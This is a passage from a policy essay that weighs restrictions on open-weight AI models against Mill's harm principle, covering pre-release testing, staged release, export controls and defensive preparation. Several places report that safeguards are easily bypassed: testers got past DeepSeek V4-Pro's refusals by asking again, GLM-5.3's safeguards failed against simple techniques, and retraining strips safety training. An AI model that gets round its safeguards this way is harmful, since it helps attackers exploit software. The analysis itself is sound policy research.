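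Dario Amodei wanted testing to be compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests he proposed in his statement for Anthropic would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment problems, where a model tends to act against its developers' intentions. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought the answers to whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He said the tests would have to be global to work, and hoped China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an engineered disease would threaten it too.

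This is a fair middle position, and it suits Mill better than a rule for all open weights, because a test can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. But a duty to test does not settle which results should block a release, or what should happen when the results are unclear. Özcan and colleagues would keep a model with unclear results out of the open tier until its developer showed that release was safe. AI Frontiers calls restriction a last resort and would let the developer publish. Amodei does not choose between these positions in his statement. Mill's principles favour the developer when the results are unclear, unless the possible harm is grave enough for Feinberg's rule to justify acting on weak evidence.

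Experts can also read similar findings differently. In 2025 the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation each published a report on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological design tools, such as those for proteins, and RAND at general language models. Both found that making such a weapon still took considerable human expertise. RAND nevertheless warned that language models were rapidly approaching the level of experts, while the National Academies described a more distant problem. A government that read only one of the reports might decide differently depending on which it read.

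### What tests before release measure

OpenAI's 2025 assessment of its gpt-oss models is a good example of a test designed for open release. Anyone could retrain the models once they were released, so testing them only as ordinary users would meet them was not enough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the model as a malicious group might. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another to solve hacking puzzles like those security experts set each other in competitions.

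OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests meant to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, where "High" is a danger level defined in OpenAI's own safety policy. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's best training methods had not achieved this. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and a comparison with rival open models suggested that it would not. The retrained versions also did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the models.

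This test was much more demanding than asking a model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. OpenAI gave the imaginary attacker better tools than most real ones would have, so the result is reassuring about attackers with ordinary means in 2025. It is less reassuring about later attackers, who will have better training methods and can apply them to the same weights. OpenAI was also assessing its own product against its own threshold, so a government that relied on such tests would want somebody else to repeat them.

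Retraining can make a model more dangerous even when nobody intends it. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. A good test result at release therefore applies to the original model, but is only weak evidence about the thousands of variants that people later make from it.

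A test also needs a comparison with what people can do without the model. An early study from MIT warned that language models could help people find information about making biological weapons, but it did not check how much of this they could find on the internet alone. Stanford HAI calls the study a cautionary tale. When RAND and OpenAI compared people who used language models with people who had only the internet, neither found that the first group did significantly better. Those results come from much weaker models than today's, so they don't measure the present danger. But a legislator who had acted on the MIT study would have restricted publication on poor evidence.

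GLM-5.3 produced a more alarming result. Zhipu built it by training GLM-5.2 further, with extra tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws then grew more than its designers had intended. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on 14 August that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls. Selected security partners examined the model in the meantime.

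Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a month after the weights were due. The researchers found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but had weak safeguards. Simple techniques got past those safeguards in most attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, but that people defending their own systems could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so readers have reason to look for other evidence. CAISI, which had published its assessment twelve days earlier, also considered the model's cyber abilities exceptional for an open-weight model.

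Tests can therefore distinguish between open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, that a blanket ban on large Chinese open models would treat alike. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking hardened software. It did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on about 20 tasks on average.

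Testers measure a model's ability, however, and a capable model does harm only if people misuse it. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and victims often conceal attacks. Investigators can sometimes identify the tool used, as they reportedly did after the South Korean bank breaches, so a year without any such finding would be much better evidence than a month.

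On the suggested reading of Mill, the cyber risk from GLM-5.3 was definite before anyone had used the model for a crime. The model's critics could identify the likely victims as people and organisations running software with unrepaired flaws. They could also describe each step of an attack, and the tests could have proved them wrong. Whether the risk was large enough to justify a restriction still depends on how many attackers would use the model and how much defenders would gain from it.

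### Why slow effects escape these tests

A tester can give a model a program with a hidden flaw and see within hours whether the model exploits it. There is no equivalent test for a decline in public trust. Experiments can measure persuasion by having volunteers read a machine-written article and checking whether it changed their minds, but they can't show what would happen if millions of people read such articles for ten years while newspapers, schools and other readers adapted to them.

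Slow effects also depend on factors other than the model's abilities. Two models could get identical scores on every test, even if one runs on a cheap laptop and the other needs a room full of expensive chips. The first may spread to fifty million people and the second to a few thousand companies, so their effects on jobs, or on how much people rely on AI, could differ enormously. Dependence on a supplier is even further from what testers examine, because it arises from prices, licences and the cost of switching.

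Regulators who decide on the basis of tests are therefore more likely to overlook diffuse and gradual harms. A regulator who tests only for cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment may approve a model that later does great damage to public debate, and no test result will show that this risk was missed. This gap gives supporters of restriction a reason to ask for other kinds of evidence, which take longer to gather, but it does not entitle them to assume the worst.

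One possible source of evidence is a common register to which police, banks and charities could report each case of AI-assisted fraud or abuse, with the date, the loss and, if known, the model. Doctors report the side effects of approved medicines in a similar way. Such a register would work best for harms made up of many separate wrongs, like sexual deepfakes. It would miss most cases in which the victim never discovers that AI was involved, and it would record almost nothing about a general loss of trust, which nobody experiences as an incident. Reports might also rise only because people had become more willing to make them.

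Long-run surveys can detect a general change if they are large and begin early enough. Suppose a survey asks 2,000 people each year whether they would believe a recording of a politician taking a bribe. About half say yes at first, and the true figure then falls by half a percentage point a year. With samples of this size, two surveys have to differ by about three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so it would take more than six years to detect the decline. If the survey asked 20,000 people, it would take about two years.

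Even then, the researchers would know only that trust had fallen. To blame open weights, they would have to rule out closed models, social media and the conduct of politicians. They might compare groups that used open models heavily with similar groups that hardly used them, or see whether trust fell faster after a major release. Neither method would be as conclusive as a laboratory test. But if trust held steady for ten years while open models became widespread, the fear would look much less justified, so the prediction can at least be refuted.

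NTIA recommended research into how people use models after release, as well as into the models themselves. A government can fund this research without forbidding anyone to release a model, so funding it does not conflict with Mill's principle. But a survey that begins after a model has spread has no baseline, and one that begins now will mostly inform decisions about future models.

### Staged release and the example of GPT-2

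A developer can gain time to look for such effects by releasing a model in stages. It might first let outside experts test the model, then offer it to the public through its own servers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. According to *Media Monitor*, many experts favoured some version of this by October 2026. Building safeguards into the weights was not yet a ready alternative, since a recent study had found that no current method withstood every tampering attempt.

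OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly fluent English. In February it said it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

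OpenAI's warning looks exaggerated as a forecast about GPT-2, but it was much better as a forecast about language models in general. By 2023, criminals could buy the phishing tool WormGPT, whose underlying model was about four times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI had foreseen a real form of misuse but expected it from a model that was probably too weak to help criminals much. A law banning large language models in 2019 because of that warning would have prevented little harm at first and held back a great deal of research.

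The outcome does not prove that the delay was pointless. OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. Misuse might also have been rare partly because the strongest version was unavailable for most of that time, though it stayed rare after that version's release in November. OpenAI also did not fully control the timetable. In August 2019, before it had released the original, two young researchers published their own model of the same size, built by following OpenAI's description.

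Nine months was long enough to notice any wave of machine-written spam, but far too short to find out whether machine-written text would wear down people's trust in what they read. By the time such text was common, many other models were producing it, so nobody could have traced any loss of trust back to GPT-2. Zhipu's two weeks with GLM-5.3 gave security experts a chance to examine the model's hacking abilities, but provided no useful information about effects that take years to appear.

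A delay can achieve more against acute harms, because defenders can use the time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model, as Fasano and colleagues report. The flaws still had to be repaired, and Anthropic never published the model's weights, but a developer that planned to publish later could give defenders the same head start. The time available is getting shorter. The lag was six to ten months in 2025, and AISI, the British government's testing institute, measured it at four to seven months in mid-2026.

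### What a year's delay is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. They showed that when better information is on its way, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out, because only someone who has not yet acted can use the information. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and the value of waiting can vary greatly, as an invented example shows.

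Suppose that publishing a model now might cause 1,000 units of harm, while holding it back for a year would deprive its users of 30 units of benefit. If the harm is coming, there is an 80% chance that it would be discovered during that year, in time for the developer to avert it. For simplicity, assume the developer does so by correcting the model, so that users lose only the year. If the harm is certain, waiting prevents 800 units of harm on average. If the harm has a 10% chance of occurring, waiting prevents an average of 80 units, well above the 30 that users lose. At 2% it prevents only 16, and the developer should publish at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the harm has more than a 3.75% chance of occurring, which is 30 divided by 800.

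A threshold like this can resolve some disputes between experts. If one expert puts the probability at 5% and another at 40%, both should still support the delay. Their disagreement matters to the decision only if one of them puts the figure below 3.75%. The calculation accounts for liberty only if the 30 units include it, and a legislator who accepts Feinberg's presumption would want the expected benefit of delay to exceed those 30 units by a clear margin before forcing an unwilling developer to wait.

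Most of this result depends on the fact that an open release can't be reversed. If the developer hosted the model instead, it could release it at once and withdraw it when the harm appeared. Suppose that the model would do 50 units of harm before the developer noticed, and that the chance of noticing within the year is again 80%. Waiting would then avert only those 50 units, and only in the 80% of cases where the developer would notice, for an expected saving of 40 units if the harm were certain. The expected saving would exceed 30 units only if the probability of harm exceeded 75%.

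For slow harms, the least plausible figure in the example is the 80% chance of discovery. A year of testing has a good chance of revealing that a model can break into banks, but little chance of revealing that it will weaken trust over a decade. If the chance of discovery is 10%, waiting saves 100 units when the harm is certain, and the threshold for delay rises from 3.75% to 30%. So the argument for delay is weaker for a slow harm than for an acute one of the same size and probability, even though the slow harm would be just as hard to undo. A longer delay would reveal more, but the benefits lost would also grow with every year that hospitals went without the model.

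All these figures assume that nobody else releases an equivalent model during the year. If a rival does, the delay may not prevent the harm, so a legislator must also estimate how soon rivals are likely to catch up. Better evidence would help whatever rivals do. If surveys and incident records that were already running raised the chance of detecting the slow harm within a year from 10% to 25%, the threshold for waiting would fall from 30% to 12%.

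## Which restrictions could meet Mill's conditions

A legislature could impose some restrictions that burden developers and users much less than a compulsory delay. Mill compared several ways of controlling a useful but dangerous product when he discussed poisons, which Victorians bought to kill rats, treat illness and occasionally commit murder.

### The sale of poisons

Mill thought the law could make sellers label a poison as dangerous, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. He rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. A farmer who wanted arsenic to kill rats would first have to find and pay a doctor.

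Mill preferred what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence". For example, the law often refuses to enforce a contract unless the parties signed it in front of witnesses. The signatures can help settle a later dispute, and they make it harder to pass off an invented contract as real. Mill suggested a similar precaution for poisons. The seller might have to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact type and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness.

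A murderer can still buy poison under this system, but a detective can later find his name and stated reason in the register. Mill thought such rules would generally be "no material impediment" to honest buyers, but would considerably hinder anyone who hoped to misuse the poison undetected. He would have accepted a ban only if murder were poison's only use.

A measure therefore passes Mill's test if it burdens honest users little and makes undetected misuse much harder. Mill counted expense as a burden. He wrote of taxes on alcohol that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who cannot afford the new price. Similarly, a rule that made open-weight models too expensive for a small hospital would amount to a prohibition for that hospital.

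### Seven measures compared

Mill applied this test to objects that criminals can use as instruments. The table extends it to seven ways of controlling model weights.

| Measure | Burden on honest users | Obstacle to undetected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation duties | Almost none | Almost none |
| Identity checks before download | Small for most people, serious for those who need anonymity | Small once somebody reposts the file |
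| Mandatory testing | Some delay, and fewer models if testing is expensive | None directly, though defenders get a warning |
| Duties on hosting sites | Small | Moderate, because abusive tools become harder to find |
| Licences to publish | Large whenever the regulator refuses one | Large only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model |
| Punishment of misuse alone | None | None beyond ordinary policing |
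| Outright ban | Loss of the model | As for licences |

**Documentation** is the closest equivalent of Mill's warning label on poisons. Any hospital would want to know that a model invents drug doses, or that its safeguards disappear when someone retrains it. The information that the EU's AI Act expects even from exempt open developers partly serves this purpose. But labels mainly prevent accidents, and a fraudster may use the same documentation to choose a model.

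**Mandatory testing** resembles the rules against adulterated goods that Mill thought legitimate in principle. If the developer only has to test the model and publish the results, the duty is like a labelling requirement, though a more expensive one, and it gives banks and hospitals time to prepare. If a bad result blocks the model's release, the duty becomes a licence. Mill warned that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to obtain differs from a ban "only in degree". The same reasoning supports Masnick, who accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while asking for conditions that would have much the same effect. Whether he is right depends on whether a careful developer could pass the test at reasonable cost or no downloadable model could ever pass it.

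**Duties on hosting sites** do well on both parts of the test. Mill would have let the authorities withdraw a drinking-house's licence if the house became "a rendezvous for concocting and preparing offences against the law". A site that lets its users share thousands of tools for making sexual pictures of real women fits that description fairly well, and the hospital loses nothing if the site has to remove those tools. But users can upload banned models to another site, as happened when models banned from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face, so the duty needs to cover every large site.

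Such a duty would not eliminate the tools and might only push them out of sight, as Mill suggested the law could do with gambling-houses. Even that would be valuable for sexual deepfakes, since a schoolboy who cannot find a tool in five minutes may give up.

**Licences to publish** leave the decision to an official, as the doctor's certificate would have left it to a doctor. An official's refusal would affect far more people than a doctor's, because it would keep the model from every possible user. Mill accepted licences for selling alcohol to be drunk on the premises, but only to keep disreputable people out of the trade and to preserve order. He rejected limits on the number of drinking-houses that aimed to reduce temptation, because they inconvenience everybody on account of the few who would abuse the opportunity. A licence that any developer can get by meeting published safety conditions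 is therefore easier to defend than a quota like Feinberg's pollution permits. Mill's objection does not rule out a quota on models, because the quota would aim to protect other people rather than to keep users from temptation, but the inconvenience to everybody would still count against it.

Vagle wants any licensing system for weights to include free-speech protections, and American law has a model for them. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court and bear the burden of proof. The same rules would suit Mill's presumption in favour of liberty, since an official could not block a release merely by failing to reply.

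**Punishing misuse alone** places no burden on honest users, and it works when the police can find the offender. They can easily identify a man who sends a deepfake of a colleague around the office, but not a fraudster abroad who runs a private copy of a model. Mill thought precautions were justified in cases like the fraudster's. A legislature that relies on punishment should therefore at least pay for enough investigators.

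**An outright ban** passes Mill's test for some products built from open weights. Mill accepted banning a poison if people bought it only for murder, and a model trained to make sexual pictures of one real woman without her consent is similar. A general-purpose model is different because it also has legitimate users, such as hospitals. Mill did not discuss a product that is useful to millions but could also help one buyer kill millions. Someone who follows him could reasonably accept a ban in that case, provided the risk is definite. Even then, the developer may be able to remove the dangerous ability before release and still give hospitals most of what they want.

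An article in Just Security proposes something close to tiered release, in which only vetted researchers could have the most dangerous models. Such vetting is a kind of certificate, but Mill objected to demanding one "in all cases". If nearly all models stay open to everybody, requiring a certificate for the few most dangerous ones burdens far fewer people.

### One download can supply everybody

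Identity checks before download look most like Mill's poison register, since the site would record who took the model and why. But a model, unlike poison, can be shared without being used up. A buyer who gives a friend half his arsenic has only half left, and a chemist has reason to be suspicious of someone who buys ten times the usual quantity. Someone who downloads a model can give copies to a million people, so recording the quantity would be useless, and the first person to download it may be the only one ever listed in the register.

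Model weights shared with a limited group can quickly become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and people who had never applied could download them.

A register can support a small research programme but cannot control a model meant for the public, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have copies. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of reposting it. If 200 vetted researchers have copies, there is about a 2% chance that at least one will repost it. If 100,000 people have copies, a repost is almost certain, since the chance that nobody reposts the model is less than one in 20,000.

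A model register is also less useful as evidence than a poison register. After a poisoning, a detective could visit the local chemists and find perhaps a dozen names. A fraudulent email does not usually show which model wrote it, and even if it did, the register might list 100,000 people around the world and still not include the fraudster. Registration can also harm honest users, though Mill assumed that an honest buyer loses nothing by giving his name. A dissident who wants a model on her laptop so that no government can trace her plans would lose some of that important protection by registering.

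Under Mill's conditions, the fact that nobody can control the copies does not by itself justify banning a model's first publication. His condition for a ban was that the product had no innocent use, and a model remains useful to a hospital even if a register fails. Supporters of stricter control would still have to show that the harm is grave enough to outweigh the loss of such uses, and that stopping one publisher would prevent that harm.

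For most models, it would be better for the law to require records elsewhere, where each use leaves a trace. Few people can run a model as large as K3 on their own machines, so the companies that rent out computing power could record their customers' identities and look into suspicious use. Companies that make DNA to order are in an even better position because they supply a physical product to a named customer, much as the chemist did. Many already check both the customer and the sequence. Someone who designed a virus with a private copy of a model might still need to order DNA from them.

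When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can make the check at the moment of use. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same question can be innocent or dangerous depending on who asks it. A vaccine researcher may need to know which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise, but an attacker could break a request for a more dangerous virus into a series of such questions. Wybitul proposes that the system give answers in high-risk fields, such as advanced virology, only to users whose institution has confirmed their affiliation. Ordinary answers would need no check.

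This proposal burdens far fewer people than a certificate for everyone, and it may let real researchers get answers that a model now refuses to give. Wybitul acknowledges that it reduces privacy and gives people outside recognised institutions less access. It also depends on a company controlling access to the model. Someone with a private copy could remove the check, so the better such controls work on hosted models, the more attractive an uncontrolled copy becomes to an attacker.

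### Safeguards inside the model

A legislature might also require developers to build in "guardrails" that stop a model from doing certain things. The philosopher Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, argues that unlimited authority to impose guardrails is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom. He would allow them only to prevent accidental misuse or, where they are a proportionate means, to stop people from violating others' rights.

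The first purpose fits John Stuart Mill's example of the man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A nurse who asks a model about a dose does not want a lethal answer, just as the man does not want to fall into the river. The second purpose is narrower than the harm principle because it covers only violations of rights. A guardrail against sexual pictures of real people clearly qualifies. A guardrail against crude political satire, meant to protect the quality of public debate, would qualify only if citizens had a right to better debate. Kevin Mills therefore gives little support to guardrails against diffuse harm, except where that harm consists of many separate wrongs, such as frauds.

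He was writing about companies' own decisions, and a company that limits its product is not using the law to coerce anyone. Still, if most people depended on three or four hosted models, the guardrails on those models would limit them about as effectively as a law. Open weights reduce the companies' power because users can remove guardrails they disagree with, but this also allows people to remove guardrails in order to violate someone's rights.

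Guardrails on an open model are therefore much better at preventing accidental harm than deliberate misuse. The nurse has no reason to remove a safeguard that protects her patient, but an attacker has a reason to remove one that blocks an attack, and may be able to get past it without removing it. When AISI, the British testing institute, tried DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits at all. A duty to filter dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because removing safeguards does not give a model abilities it never learned, though someone with enough data and computing power may be able to train them in.

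Kevin Mills concludes that people may have to get used to developers releasing technologies that some users will misuse, because this is one of the drawbacks of liberty. That conclusion is reasonable for spam and bad taste but much less convincing for an engineered virus, where the violation of rights would be severe enough for his own condition of proportion to allow stronger guardrails.

### How much time the gap allows

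A restriction that otherwise meets Mill's conditions must also reduce the harm. Mill thought restraints on trade were wrong when they failed to produce the results their supporters wanted. A national rule on model weights can fail in this way if a developer in another country publishes an equivalent model.

One useful measure is how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind the July 2026 estimate of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks that tested particular hacking skills, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated computer networks. One test was a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2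 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. Suppose a hospital group needs eight months to replace its vulnerable software after a closed model first shows what attackers will soon be able to do. It finishes in time if the gap is ten months, but if the gap is five months, criminals have an open model of the same ability for three months before the work is done.

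AISI noted that it had tested only cyber skills and that its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack. It also warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed ones had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, released later that summer, suggested that they could. For general ability, *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about three months.

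Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months also leaves out price. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it most resembled, on tasks that both solved every time. An attacker with $1,000 could attempt about 3,570 such tasks with the open model and 80 with the closed one. Defenders save just as much, but a criminal who tries thousands of targets needs only a few successes.

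The gap gives defenders some time with or without restrictions on open weights. An American ban on publication would do little to lengthen the gap, because the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories, as an Atlantic Council article points out. The ban would take American models away from honest users and leave attackers with the better Chinese ones. Hedlin adds that it would weaken the American negotiating position, because China could dismiss proposed safety rules for open models as an attempt to hold back its industry if the United States had no open models of its own.

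### Where export controls can work

The United States tried a different kind of control in June 2026, on hosted models. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

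According to Lawfare, this was the first time the country had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Within days, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

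The order did badly on Mill's test because it took two models away from every honest customer to keep them from some foreigners. It did deny attackers the strongest models for a time, since GLM-5.2 was several months behind. But a narrower order could have done the same while burdening customers much less, for instance by restricting only the cyber abilities that worried the department. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review observed that nobody had settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

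Export law is even less suited to published weights, because it generally does not cover technology that is already freely available to the public. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control the weights of advanced models, but exempted published ones because, it said, the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". Gomes calls the rule "largely symbolic" for this reason. Under the rule, a developer needed a licence to send secret weights to a foreign customer but not to publish them. The government began to rescind the rule that May. Removing the exemption would have raised free-speech questions, because developers would then have needed permission to publish.

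Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are the obvious point because few companies can make the best ones and, like Mill's poisons but unlike model weights, they cannot be copied digitally. Limits on chips and overseas computing can also noticeably slow developers. Moonshot expected its major releases to take twice as long if it lost all its computing access abroad.

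Six extra months could be enough for a hospital to repair its software. But chip limits slow down every use of AI in the country they target, including its use in Chinese hospitals, so they are an imprecise way to prevent misuse. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may provide extra time but are unlikely to succeed in the end, because people all over the world now adapt and improve open models. The delay therefore justifies the drawbacks only if defenders use the extra time.

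### China's undecided policy

The Chinese government could do more than any other to limit the supply of powerful open weights. Webster thinks it certainly has the means to stop Chinese companies from publishing them, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change its mind, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because China already checks the identity of people who use its online platforms and the best models need expensive hardware.

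On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's aims included preventing the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not the use of a Chinese model by people abroad through a website or app. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt anything already public. The strictest rules would apply to a few special cases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

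Some exporters had to register from the day of the announcement, although public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release by 22 October. This registration scheme is almost the reverse of Mill's register, because the state records who supplies the product but not who takes it. If the licence is automatic, honest users lose very little, but it hardly hinders criminals either.

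The system could still become important, because a government that registers every publisher can refuse one later. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke takes the draft as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, even though it is not doing so now. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for openness and considers what that might mean for other countries' control over their own AI.

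Predictions about either government have been unreliable. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist. By mid-October, it had not blacklisted any over distillation. Legislators in other countries should therefore not assume either that Chinese models will keep coming or that they will stop.

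A restriction prevents little harm as long as one capable developer elsewhere keeps publishing open-weight models. If China stopped publishing its strongest models, restrictions in the United States and Europe would prevent much more harm. Existing copies would still circulate, but attackers would be limited to older or weaker models while closed models improved. Honest users would also lose more, particularly in countries that rely on Chinese models because they have few alternatives.

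An agreement between the two governments would be more reliable than guessing what Beijing will decide next. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither limits publication, but both could be a starting point for an agreement on the most dangerous abilities. Such a narrow agreement would fit Mill's principles better than a race to close every model.

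### Preparing for the harm

A government can also make misuse less damaging without restricting the model. Banks can call customers back to check large transfers to new accounts, hospitals can repair their software, and election officials can publish polling dates in a place every voter knows. Özcan and colleagues propose a system of tiered release and also want governments to invest in this kind of preparation. AISI regards the months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to use.

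Preparation works against every model, wherever it came from. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of frauds depend on open weights and that a ban would lead two-thirds of those fraudsters to switch to another tool. The ban would then prevent 10% of frauds. If call-backs by banks stopped 40% of all frauds, they would prevent four times as many, and nobody would need to know which model the fraudsters had used. Call-backs are useful even if very little fraud turns out to depend on open weights.

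The same advantage applies to most diffuse and gradual harms. A government that wants people to be able to trust recordings can help broadcasters prove that their footage is genuine, without first settling whether open models, closed models or politicians have done the most damage to trust. If it fears dependence on one developer, it can require public bodies to plan how they would change supplier.

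Subsidies for safer models would also leave people free to choose. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay developers who produce strong open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Honest users might then prefer the safer models because they also performed well. Attackers would keep using the others, so the subsidy would reduce accidents and dependence more than crime.

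Preparation also has drawbacks. A bank's call-back delays honest customers, and a law requiring it is coercion too, though banks already have a duty to look after their customers' money. Preparation can also be unfair, because it makes potential victims and taxpayers deal with a danger that somebody else created. Telling a girl to take her photographs off the internet so that nobody can fake a sexual picture of her puts the burden on the wrong person. In that case the law should act against the people who make the pictures and the sites that supply their tools.

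Some harms also leave too little time to prepare. A vaccine, for example, takes much longer to produce than a software fix. Preparation is therefore a poor substitute for restriction where a single misuse could kill very large numbers of people. A gradual loss of human influence is also hard to prepare for, because the proposed remedies are still vague.

When preparation is possible but slow, it can justify a short restriction that would otherwise be hard to defend. A government might ask a developer to hold back a model for four months while hospitals fix the flaws it can exploit. The developer and its users would know the reason for the delay, and could object if the hospitals had done nothing by the second month. If the hospitals finished early, the government would have no reason to continue the delay.
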